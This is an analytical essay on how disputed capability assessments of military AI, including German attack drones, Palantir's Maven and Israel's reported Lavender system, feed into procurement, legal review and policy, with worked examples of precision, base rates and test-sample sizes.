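# How disputed assessments of what military AI can do shape its governance

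## What a capability assessment is and where it enters decisions

Governments buy, field, restrict and ban military AI systems based partly on claims about what those systems can do, and informed people often dispute these claims. *Germany news* (Connor and Shelton, 2026) reports that on 25 February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, approved initial contracts worth about €536 million for attack drones from two start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence. The committee capped the purchase well below what the Defence Ministry had sought. Germany's chief of defence, Carsten Breuer, had said the drones' hit rate was above 90% and that this was enough to start buying, while press reports described missed targets and drones that would not take off.

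A capability assessment is a judgement of what a system can do under stated conditions, offered to inform a decision. Breuer's figure is one, though few of the conditions behind it are public. An assessment is contested when informed parties dispute the facts, the measure chosen, or what the evidence implies about real use. It becomes a political instrument when someone uses it to win or block a decision, regardless of whether it is true or was meant for that use. One of the documents in the German dispute was a presentation by a Defence Ministry unit, dated 20 November 2025. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) recounts that Bloomberg obtained the presentation and reported on it on 19 January 2026. This gave people in the public dispute a ministry briefing to cite five weeks before the vote, though nothing suggests that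 it was written for that purpose.

### The steps from claim to decision

An assessment informs a decision in five steps: people say what the system does, pick a measure, run a test, infer from the test how the system will perform in real use, and decide. In the German case, people disagreed at every step.

Helsing's drones for Ukraine were supposed to have three AI functions: mid-flight guidance, final-approach guidance, and visual target acquisition. According to the Kyiv Post's summary of Bloomberg's account of the ministry presentation, the drones lacked the components for all three. If so, a hit rate measured on fully equipped drones is for a different product from the one in Ukraine. Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected many of the findings Bloomberg put to it. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the document.

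The measure matters because a hit rate needs a denominator. A count of hits per launch leaves out every drone that stays on the ground, and the same presentation put the share of Helsing's HX-2 drones that managed to launch in frontline tests at 25%. Suppose a quarter of a batch gets into the air and nine in ten of those hit. Then 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so fewer than a quarter of the drones supplied hit anything, and "90%" and "22.5%" are both correct descriptions of the batch. (The two inputs come from separate trials, and Helsing denies the launch failures, so this is arithmetic and no estimate of the HX-2.)

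A hit rate also depends on which firings are counted. *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* describes leaked results from a secret comparison in October 2025, in which the HX-2 hit in all 17 launches, Stark's Virtus missed its target twice, and a competing system from the arms maker Rheinmetall did not take part. Virtus also missed in both of its strike attempts in an exercise at a British base in Kenya, The Jerusalem Post reported. Breuer spoke of "recent tests", which may have been different firings. The Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, added that every participating manufacturer had scored direct hits, which would be true even of a manufacturer with one hit and many misses.

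Parties who accept a test score can still disagree about what it predicts. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises the German newspaper's reporting, gives the HX-2 drone five hits in 14 cases in Ukraine and attributes the misses mostly to the drone's own faults, such as unstable video, rather than to Russian air defences. Helsing said it was confident that test performance would "translate well into high hit rates on the battlefield", even under electronic jamming. Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* reports that the company also denied Ukraine had lost interest and said orders were growing after successful frontline tests.

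At the last step, the dispute may not be about performance. The Greens and the Left criticised the deal chiefly because the US investor Peter Thiel holds a stake in Stark. IMI, a German anti-militarist research group, complained that the public was debating whether the drones worked properly and hardly discussing whether Germany should own such weapons. It is hard to tell from the reporting how much doubts about hit rates, rather than about Thiel, contributed to the committee's cap.

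### Three kinds of system

Decision-support systems are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. The best-known example began as Project Maven. The US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, launched it in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects and people in images and video from aircraft and satellites (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). Google dropped its contract for the project after more than four thousand employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and the software company Palantir took over.

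The resulting platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, brings satellite imagery, drone footage, radar and intelligence reports together in one interface. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a critical essay that draws on public demonstrations and training material, describes how it works. An operator turns a point on a map into a formal detection with three clicks. The detection then moves through columns representing stages of the decision. The software ranks the available weapons for the strike, and an officer picks one and sends the package on for approval or execution. The US military was using the system in every combatant command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Officials tend to cite volume when they praise it. For example, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited it with helping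 to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

The boundary of this category is unsettled. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing information and a platform for command and control are "two fundamentally different things". DefenseScoop (2026) quoted Stanley as saying that users now go from identifying a target to acting on it "all from one system". Evidence that Maven is good at sharing information would not show that it is good at command and control.

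An autonomous weapon, as a working definition, is one that selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The German drones come close to meeting this definition. They are loitering munitions, aircraft that circle over an area and then dive on a target, and they use AI to recognize targets. But Connor and Shelton describe an operator who orders the attack, which would put the drones outside the definition. A software update could bring them within it without visibly changing the airframe.

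Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. On 1 May 2026, after a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of its model Claude, the Pentagon went from one to eight approved vendors of frontier models on its most highly classified networks (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). Kane and Chaudhry point out that these models do many tasks and change constantly, so a test done before fielding quickly goes out of date. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy nevertheless requires it to adopt models within 30 days of their release.

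The categories overlap in practice. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. *Kill Chain* says that older computer-vision and sensor-fusion software detects targets, and that language models only summarise documents and answer queries. Both accounts rest on public material, and they may be partly compatible, since a language model could help rank targets that other software found. Anyone who assesses "the AI" in Maven has to say which component they mean.

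### Who assesses, and what they stand to gain

| Who assesses | What they judge | Their stake in a favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own product | Orders, investment and foreign customers |
| Programme offices, which manage a purchase for the military | The system in their charge | Funding and schedule hold; a bad result can bring delay or cancellation |
| DOT&E, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Weapons and equipment in realistic trials | No sales depend on it; good news avoids a quarrel with the armed services, bad news shows why the office exists |
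| Intelligence agencies | Mostly rivals' systems | A finding that a rival's system works supports requests for money at home; an agency usually takes more blame for missing a threat than for overstating one |
| Legislative auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office | Cost, schedule and the adequacy of testing | Little; legislators notice the problems that auditors find |
| Outside scientists | Public evidence, or whatever a sponsor shows them | Praise can bring access and funding; criticism can make a reputation and cost the access |

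These stakes follow from each assessor's position. They do not show that anyone has distorted a result, and they are seldom as clear-cut as a table suggests. Stark had an obvious interest when it announced, on signing the contract, that joint tests had shown the "performance, accuracy and reliability" of Virtus (STARK, 2026). Breuer had no drones to sell, but he had required that the drones be operational with the German brigade in Lithuania by 2027, and a poor hit rate would have endangered his own deadline. The ministry held more than one view, since the unfavourable presentation also came from inside it.

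Congress created DOT&E to have one assessor who does not answer to the people buying the weapon. Under the statute, as published by GovInfo, the President appoints the director from civilian life, without regard to party and with the Senate's consent, and must give both houses the reasons for any removal. The statute defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether "typical military users" could use the item effectively in combat. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a companion law bars contractor employees who worked on a system from running its operational tests, and computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test. The office still depends on the department for its staff, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut sharply in 2025.

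### Where an assessment has force

Capability assessments enter decisions most visibly at contract award. The German committee dealt with the dispute by making later funding depend on later evidence. It capped each contract at €1 billion and required fresh parliamentary approval for anything above that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). The original plan had provided for up to €4.3 billion for the two together, as DroneXL (2026) reported. The committee also required that the drones pass qualification, the military's formal acceptance testing, before the ministry can buy series-production models. Virtus passed the live-warhead stage of qualification at the end of August 2026 and the HX-2 did so in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition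 Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). Other stages remained, and firm orders still covered only the munitions needed for qualification, as Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) notes.

Approval to field a system is a separate decision, and US law gives assessments less force in it than one might expect. A major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until its initial operational test "is completed", in the older wording that CounselStack reproduces. Congress has since reworded the rule but kept the restriction. The test must be complete, but the law does not require the system to pass it. The department may also use a system before DOT&E has reported on it, but the director must then send the report as soon as possible. Requirements that rest only on Pentagon policy are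 weaker still, because the January 2026 strategy set up a board that can waive them. Maven was already in wide use, including in the war with Iran, when Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered its conversion into a formal programme with its own budget line in March 2026. His memo listed "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" among the things this would make possible, according to Bloomberg (2026).

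Capability assessments also inform legal reviews of weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Germany is a party. The United States is not, but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The lawyers need facts about performance because the Protocol forbids attacks with weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective. To apply that rule to a drone, for example, they may need to know whether it can tell a truck carrying soldiers from one carrying vegetables. States need not publish these reviews. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare", so it is unclear whether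 Article 36 covers it.

A threat estimate is an assessment of what a rival's forces can do now or will be able to do. It enters decisions through budgets and force plans. The third of the five steps is mostly missing here because the rival will not provide its system for a trial, so the assessor has to work from observation, intelligence and the rival's announcements.

In treaty negotiations, capability claims help settle what a ban would cover, who would give up something useful by accepting it, and whether anyone could detect cheating. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, found no global agreement on military AI as of November 2025, only overlapping non-binding frameworks. An assessment therefore matters in such talks as a practical reason to sign or refuse, but has very little legal force.

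### Political use and error

Firing records and independent trials can help show whether an assessment is true. Whether someone is using it politically is a separate question, which depends on who released the finding, when, and what decision was pending.

People can use a sound finding to campaign for a particular decision. Someone leaked the results of the secret October trial to journalists while the ministry was deciding whose drones to buy. No public evidence contradicts the count of 17 hits in 17 launches, but even if it is right, the leak helped Helsing against its competitors. Proof that the source wanted Helsing to win would explain the leak, but it would not affect whether the count is accurate.

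People can also sincerely believe a mistaken assessment. In the late 1960s the US Air Force scattered about 20,000 acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North Vietnamese supply route through the jungle, and used computers to predict where truck convoys would be. *Kill Chain* recounts that the Air Force claimed 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged over the campaign. The CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks it believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Earl Tilford, an Air Force historian, concluded that the service had succeeded "only in fooling itself". Reconnaissance flights searched for the wrecks by day and did not find them, which was evidence against the count regardless of anyone's motives.

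## What an accuracy figure says and leaves out

A drone either hits its target or misses it, but the German dispute shows that even this leaves much room for argument. Software that recognises targets is harder to score because it can either miss a real target or flag something that is not one. A single percentage either combines these two kinds of mistake or ignores one of them.

### One system and five measures

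Suppose a system looks at 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 90 of the launchers and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which makes 495 false alarms, and correctly ignores the remaining 9,405. The usual measures all come from these four counts.

| Measure | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all vehicles that the system classifies correctly | (90 + 9,405) / 10,000 | about 95% |
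| Precision | Share of flagged vehicles that really are launchers | 90 / (90 + 495) | about 15% |
| Recall | Share of launchers that the system finds | 90 / (90 + 10) | 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of the other vehicles that the system wrongly flags | 495 / (495 + 9,405) | 5% |
| Base rate | Share of launchers among all the vehicles | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |

So the system is about 95% accurate, but about 85% of its flags are wrong. A seller would truthfully quote the 95%, or say that the system finds nine launchers in ten, while a critic would, just as truthfully, quote the 85% or the 495 lorries and buses on the target list. The figure a commander needs depends on the plan. A commander who intends to strike whatever the system flags needs its precision, the share of flags that are correct, while one who is worried about incoming missiles needs to know about the 10 launchers it missed.

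Accuracy is the least useful of the measures when targets are rare. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, a system that flags nothing is 99% accurate. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose it over a less accurate system that does find launchers.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

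With recall at 90% and the false positive rate at 5%, precision is about 95% if half the vehicles are launchers, 15% if one in a hundred is, and under 2% if one in a thousand is. A developer could therefore test on equal numbers of launchers and lorries, honestly report a precision of 95%, and sell the same software for use in the field, where launchers are much rarer and most of its flags would be wrong.

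Whether 15% is bad depends on how the flags are used. An analyst who would otherwise have to check 10,000 vehicles now has 585 to check, and most of the launchers are among them, so the system is a useful filter. Using the flags as a target list would be disastrous, because about 85% of the flagged vehicles are not launchers.

Most systems of this kind also produce a score rather than a yes or no, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. With a lower threshold, the system flags more real targets but also raises more false alarms, so an accuracy figure is incomplete without the threshold used.

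The word "precision" has another meaning in military use, where a precision weapon lands close to its aim point. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) gives the example of a watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but is set three hours behind. Similarly, a bomb can land within a metre of its aim point and destroy the wrong house.

### Maven against human analysts

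The best-known public figures for Maven's object recognition date from December 2017, when the software worked on live video from a small ScanEagle drone over a battlefield in the Middle East. According to a press report from that month, reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017), it identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% just over a week into the trial, after a handful of software updates. In 2024 Bloomberg compared the software with soldiers. According to Nordot, which relays the figures, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60%, and dropped to 30% in snow.

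These numbers show how much a score can depend on where and when someone measures it. A week of adjustments raised accuracy by 20 points in one place, and snow lowered it by 30 in another. Because the objects and the imagery were different in 2017 and 2024, the numbers are not evidence that Maven got worse between those years.

The tank figures appear to measure recall, the share of tanks in the images that the soldiers and the software each recognised. If so, they leave out false alarms, and a program that called every vehicle a tank would score 100%. Without a false positive rate for both the soldiers and the software, nobody can work out how many of the vehicles Maven labelled as tanks were tractors, or whether the soldiers were better overall or just more willing to call something a tank.

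Recognition software that is worse than a person at finding tanks can still help that person. If soldiers miss 16% of tanks, the software misses 40%, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same tank 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4% of the time, so together they find about 94%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a tank under a tree is hard for both to spot. Combining them also means getting the false alarms of both.

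Image recognition has improved considerably since 2024, so the figures are better treated as history than as a description of Maven today. According to Harper, a Pentagon official said at a conference in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System. This is evidence of adoption, but people adopt software for many reasons besides accuracy.

### The 90% figure for Lavender

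Perhaps the most widely quoted accuracy figure in this field comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed them for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. They described a system called Lavender that rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely that person is to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, they said, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that it was right about affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers act on the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Ynetnews, citing The Guardian, gives the same percentage and the same account of random sampling, but this appears to be the same internal check, not a second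 measurement.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the account. In a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they deny using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. They say that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", that it is not a list of people eligible for attack, and that analysts must independently verify each target. The statement does not include an accuracy figure.

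Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with an Israeli officer's earlier public remarks. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, explained a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation is good evidence that such a tool existed, but it does not show how officers used it in October 2023 or confirm the 90% figure.

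If the officers' account is right, the 90% is a precision figure, because the staff sampled people whom the system had already marked. One officer said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. At 90% precision, 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked, though this is only an illustration because the two figures may come from different times. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 errors would also mean a false positive rate of under 0.2%, and a seller could claim that the system correctly clears more than 99.8% of civilians. The account doesn't give the recall, which is the share of actual militants that the system found.

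The sample size is a minor problem compared with the threshold. If the sample was 300 people, sampling error alone would leave the true figure between about 87% and 93%. But the senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". A lower threshold normally means lower precision, so an accuracy figure measured at one threshold would not hold for the others.

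The check may also have missed cases where a phone had changed hands. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose this way, for example when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother. A reviewer could confirm that the registered owner belonged to Hamas and mark the case as correct, even though someone else was now carrying the phone. It is not publicly known whether the reviewers looked for this.

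Even a perfect score would not account for the other people in the house. The officers said that the army usually struck these men at home and at first accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF reply that they assess each strike individually and do not attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If ten such strikes killed everyone present, 110 people would die. At 90% precision, 9 of them would be militants (about 8%), and at 100% precision, 10 would be (about 9%). In this example, the civilian death toll depends far more on how many civilians commanders are willing to kill than on the accuracy of the software.

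### Who supplies the right answers

Testers score a system by comparing its output with labels they treat as correct, which engineers call the ground truth. The score therefore measures agreement with whoever wrote the labels. This matters little for tanks, because people who get a good look at a tank generally agree on what it is. There is much more room for disagreement about who is a combatant.

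Some of the disagreement about Lavender came from inside the army. A source who had worked with the team that trained it told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Another source asked whether unpaid helpers or former members of Hamas counted as operatives. B. said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the system started to flag police officers and civil defence staff. Reviewers who shared the broad definition would have counted a policeman as a correct identification, so they could have honestly arrived at the 90% figure even if the laws of war protected many of the people they counted.

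The system's probable training method makes its errors harder to measure. Human Rights Watch thinks it uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give the software a set of known militants and a much larger set of people whose status is unknown. The software identifies what the known militants have in common and ranks everyone else by how closely they match. Because the data include no confirmed civilians, they cannot show on their own whether an unlabelled person the software flags is a militant. The false positive rate therefore has to come from a separate investigation or from an assumption about how many militants there are.

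The method is an ordinary one and can work well when the known cases are typical and someone checks the results, so Human Rights Watch's conclusion that the process rests largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" is too strong as a judgement of the method. But war disrupts the patterns such software relies on. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 lists frequent changes of phone or address among the signs that could raise a person's rating. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. The book does not mention Lavender by name, but if Lavender used that sign, it suddenly applied to a large part of the population.

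US drone strikes had a similar problem with labels before Maven. Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* cites Bureau of Investigative Journalism data on 3,341 people killed in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015: 190 children, 534 civilians, 52 high-profile targets and 2,565 people categorized as "other". The civilian share of the dead was about 22% if everyone in "other" was a combatant and 98% if no one was. Narrowing that range would require information about who these people were and an agreed rule for classifying them, which better cameras and bombs would not provide.

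Official labels can be just as opaque. The Intercept (2019) describes a US military finding that classed the people killed in a strike in Somalia as terrorists based on "circumstantial factors". The military did not say what those factors were or what it meant by an association with the armed group al Shabaab. Anyone who used that finding as ground truth would be scoring the software against criteria the military did not disclose.

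### Suchman's argument

Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology at Lancaster University, argues that claims of accuracy conflate whether a weapon strikes its designated target with whether that target was legitimate. Making a weapon better at hitting designated targets does not correct mistakes in choosing them. She takes the idea of questioning how accuracy is established from Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missiles, whose engineers had a fixed site to aim at. In counterterrorism the enemy seldom wears a uniform, and on her account the US military has instead relied on profiling by ethnicity, behaviour and association.

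To identify objects automatically, software needs its categories defined in advance. Suchman notes that people labelled the 150,000 images in Maven's first training set by hand, using 38 classes of object. The Pentagon did not publish the classes, and it refused to release any of the 5,000 documents about Google's part in the project. She asks what makes a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from press coverage of Maven. Once such a label is in the data, the software can apply it consistently and earn a high accuracy score, which looks like evidence that the category is sound.

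A strike in Syria in October 2019 fits her distinction closely. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. A passenger named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The detection was correct as object recognition, because there was a vehicle there, and in a test it would have raised Maven's score.

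Suchman's distinction holds up well, and the Lavender and Pakistan figures both support it. She goes further when she writes that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" operations that are already discriminatory and indiscriminate. The strikes she cites as evidence came mostly before Maven, when people did the identifying, so they show that the category was vague but not what automation adds. Some recognition tasks also have clear categories. Software that detects a child walking into the frame just before a strike would prevent a death however "combatant" is defined. Her claim is easier to defend if it is limited to cases where the category is vague. In those cases, automation applies the category to many more people, and the accuracy score does not reflect the vagueness.

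### The comparison with human error

Defenders of automated targeting reply that it should be compared with human analysts, not with perfection. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Advocates of autonomous weapons argue more broadly that such weapons would spare civilians.

The human record is poor. Artificial Bureaucracy recounts that Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's targeting of Iraqi leaders during the 2003 invasion, recommended fifty strikes, and that none killed its intended target. The bombs landed where they were aimed, but the intelligence was wrong. In 1999 CIA analysts looking for a Yugoslav supply office had a street address but no coordinates. They estimated the position from three outdated maps, and the strike hit the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the building they wanted. Better image recognition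 would not have prevented either failure. Software that relies on an outdated record repeats its errors, as apparently happened in 2026 with the school in Minab, Iran.

Suchman answers the argument from human error by saying that real situations in irregular war are too uncertain for anyone to specify in an algorithm. This is a reason to doubt that software can make the whole judgement, but software might still make fewer mistakes than people on a given part of it, which could be measured.

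However, there is no single human error rate to measure against. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British and American officers took turns leading shifts in the same air operations centre. A study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, which Artificial Bureaucracy summarises, found no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage on the British-led shifts. The British officers worked more slowly and under tighter rules of engagement, so the difference may come from the rules as much as from the people. Either way, a seller can make the software look better by comparing it with a hurried human team instead of a careful one, and a critic can do the reverse.

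Counts of civilian deaths are also disputed. When The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) was published, the US military's Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia. The article reported that Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, put the number since 2007 at between 71 and 139. In the campaign against Islamic State, an independent investigation quoted by Common Dreams (2017) found that one in five of the coalition strikes it identified had killed a civilian. The United States accepted that it had killed more than 140 civilians in two attacks in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Such a total does not show how often anyone mistook a civilian for a fighter, since commanders sometimes order strikes they expect to kill civilians.

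Somalia provides one of the few public before-and-after comparisons for Maven, whose software arrived at a base there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), summarising Shabibi's article, gives 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths tripled, but strikes more than doubled, so deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

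These figures count against the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, but they are weak evidence that it made them more dangerous. In March 2017 President Trump had declared parts of the country an area of active hostilities, which exempted strikes there from rules meant to protect civilians. That change alone could account for the rise. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the number of US strikes Maven's algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI anywhere. Shabibi concludes that it is close to impossible to establish AI's part in civilian harm in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

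A fair comparison would give analysts and software the same cases and the same time to decide, with targets as rare as they are in the field. It would record misses and false alarms for both, and it would also test analysts working with the software, since that is how armies use it. Testers would have to establish the right answers without relying on either side's files, for instance by interviewing witnesses on the ground. Agreement among analysts is not enough, since the reviewers who passed the Chinese embassy as a target were relying on one another's approvals. Analysts may also disagree. *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2023) describes a US review, obtained through a freedom of information request, of a 2018 strike whose dead included a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. The review recorded that analysts disagreed about who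 was in the target vehicle and could not settle how many people there were.

For real operations, investigators would also need records showing which strikes used AI, at which step, and which people analysts or software considered and cleared. Without records of the people cleared, nobody can calculate a false positive rate for the analysts or the software.

They would also need the number of decisions, because a lower error rate can go with far more errors. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the list of people whom Israel would strike at home had only a few dozen names, all senior commanders, and that an officer had investigated each one individually. If officers had been wrong about half of a list of 50, they would have marked 25 people by mistake. At 90% precision, a list of 37,000 contains 3,700 mistakes.

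## What tests and combat records can show

Even a fair comparison between software and analysts would only show how each did in the comparison. A commander wants to know how the system will do in a war. The argument that leads from one to the other has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system worked under test conditions T.
2. War conditions W are like T in the ways that matter.
3. So the system will work in W.

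Testers can establish how well a system performs under test conditions by running trials and counting the results. Applying those results to war requires a judgement that the conditions are similar enough, and more trials under the same test conditions don't support that judgement. It depends on knowing which differences between test and wartime conditions affect the system. Fog, for example, greatly affects a camera but has little effect on a missile's guidance computer. People who accept every figure in a test report can therefore still disagree about how the system will perform in a war.

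An enemy can also deliberately make combat conditions less like test conditions. One member of Ukraine's drone industry told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. A trial against vehicles parked in the open would not have predicted that low detection rate.

### Missile tests over the Pacific

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the University of Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a long dispute over the second premise. In a nuclear war, American land-based missiles would have flown north over the Arctic from silos in states such as Montana and North Dakota to the Soviet Union. In tests they flew west from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, and none had flown the wartime route.

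The route matters because the missile's guidance relies on a stored model of the Earth's gravitational field. Instruments on board measure acceleration, and a computer uses the measurements to calculate the missile's position. The instruments cannot sense gravity, so the computer adds its effect from the model. The field is slightly uneven, and if the model were wrong along the Arctic route, every warhead would miss in the same direction. Flights over the Pacific would not reveal the error.

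A shared error of this kind can do more harm than random scatter. Engineers usually state a missile's accuracy as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads are expected to land. Suppose the Pacific tests give a CEP of 200 metres. If the Arctic route then shifts every warhead by 300 metres, only about 16% will land within 200 metres of the target instead of 50%. (This assumes that the scatter follows a normal distribution and is equal in all directions.)

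J. Edward Anderson, an engineering professor who had worked on guidance instruments, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1981 that such a bias existed. James Schlesinger had conceded much of the point in 1974, when as defence secretary he told senators that test flights over the Pacific were little help in working out accuracy against the Soviet Union. Critics also pointed out that the Air Force took test missiles out of their silos, shipped them to Vandenberg and fitted them with instruments before launch. In the 1960s it tried four times to launch modified Minuteman missiles, with only a few seconds' worth of fuel, from operational silos, and only the first attempt worked.

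Defenders of the missiles replied that satellites had mapped the gravitational field well, and that errors in the gravity model caused only a small part of the total miss. This is a good reply because people can check a gravity map without firing a missile. It makes a 300-metre shift unlikely, but it doesn't explain the failures in the silos.

MacKenzie concluded that test results could not end the argument on their own, because each side needed other knowledge to say whether test and war were alike. He also showed that the same doubt served different causes. Senator Barry Goldwater, who wanted to keep bombers, called the missiles undependable in 1964. In the early 1980s the doubt suited people who thought that Americans exaggerated the danger of a Soviet first strike. (MacKenzie called the pattern he saw in who doubted the missiles and who trusted them the "certainty trough".)

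The defenders' reply is harder to make for AI. Engineers have equations for a missile's flight, so they can list the sources of error and estimate each one. They have no comparable equations for a neural network that recognises tanks. They could not have calculated that snow would halve Maven's score, and could only find out by testing it on snowy pictures. A developer who claims that untested conditions resemble the tested ones therefore has less to support the claim than the missile engineers had.

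### How many trials are enough

The first premise can also be weaker than it looks. If a system works with probability R each time, and the trials are independent, the chance that it works n times in a row is R to the power n. Suppose a tester wants to claim with 95% confidence that a system is at least 99% reliable. The run of successes has to be so long that a system with a reliability of exactly 99% would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

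0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

This takes 299 trials without a single failure. With one failure, it takes 473. Shorter runs support weaker claims:

| Trials, all successful | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | at least 47% |
| 17 | at least 84% |
| 29 | at least 90% |
| 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 | at least 99% |

A very good system would be expected to succeed in four attempts out of four, but a system that works only 47% of the time would also do so in about one series out of twenty. The 17 hits in 17 launches in the secret German drone trial could likewise have come from a drone with a true hit rate of 84%. A drone that hits nine times in ten would hit 17 times in a row about one time in six.

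The calculation also assumes that the tester reports every trial. If a developer runs several short series and publishes only the one without failures, the stated confidence level is invalid.

Weapons testers can seldom afford 299 launches, and they reasonably object that they already know how the components performed and have simulations and records of similar weapons. Using this evidence reduces the number of launches they need, but someone again has to judge whether the simulation is enough like the weapon, or the older weapon enough like the new one.

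A developer can score an image recognition system on a million pictures overnight, but the pictures are rarely independent. Ten thousand frames of one tank on one afternoon are closer to a single trial than to ten thousand. The system also has to work in many different conditions. Six factors with two possible values each, such as day or night and snow or no snow, produce 64 combinations. Showing even 90% reliability in each combination would take 29 independent trials without a failure, or 1,856 in total.

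### When the system changes after the test

Applying a test result to a later version of a system assumes that the two versions are alike in the ways that matter. This is easy to defend for a truck with new tyres. It is harder to defend for a retrained neural network, because retraining can alter any of the network's internal settings and can improve performance on some tasks while worsening it on others.

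A new version of a system can have a higher average score and still fail on images that the old version labeled correctly. Suppose the old version labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one 930. The new version could have gained 60 images that the old one got wrong and lost 30 that it got right. If those 30 are all pictures of school buses, a commander who learned to trust the old version around schools is worse off with the new one.

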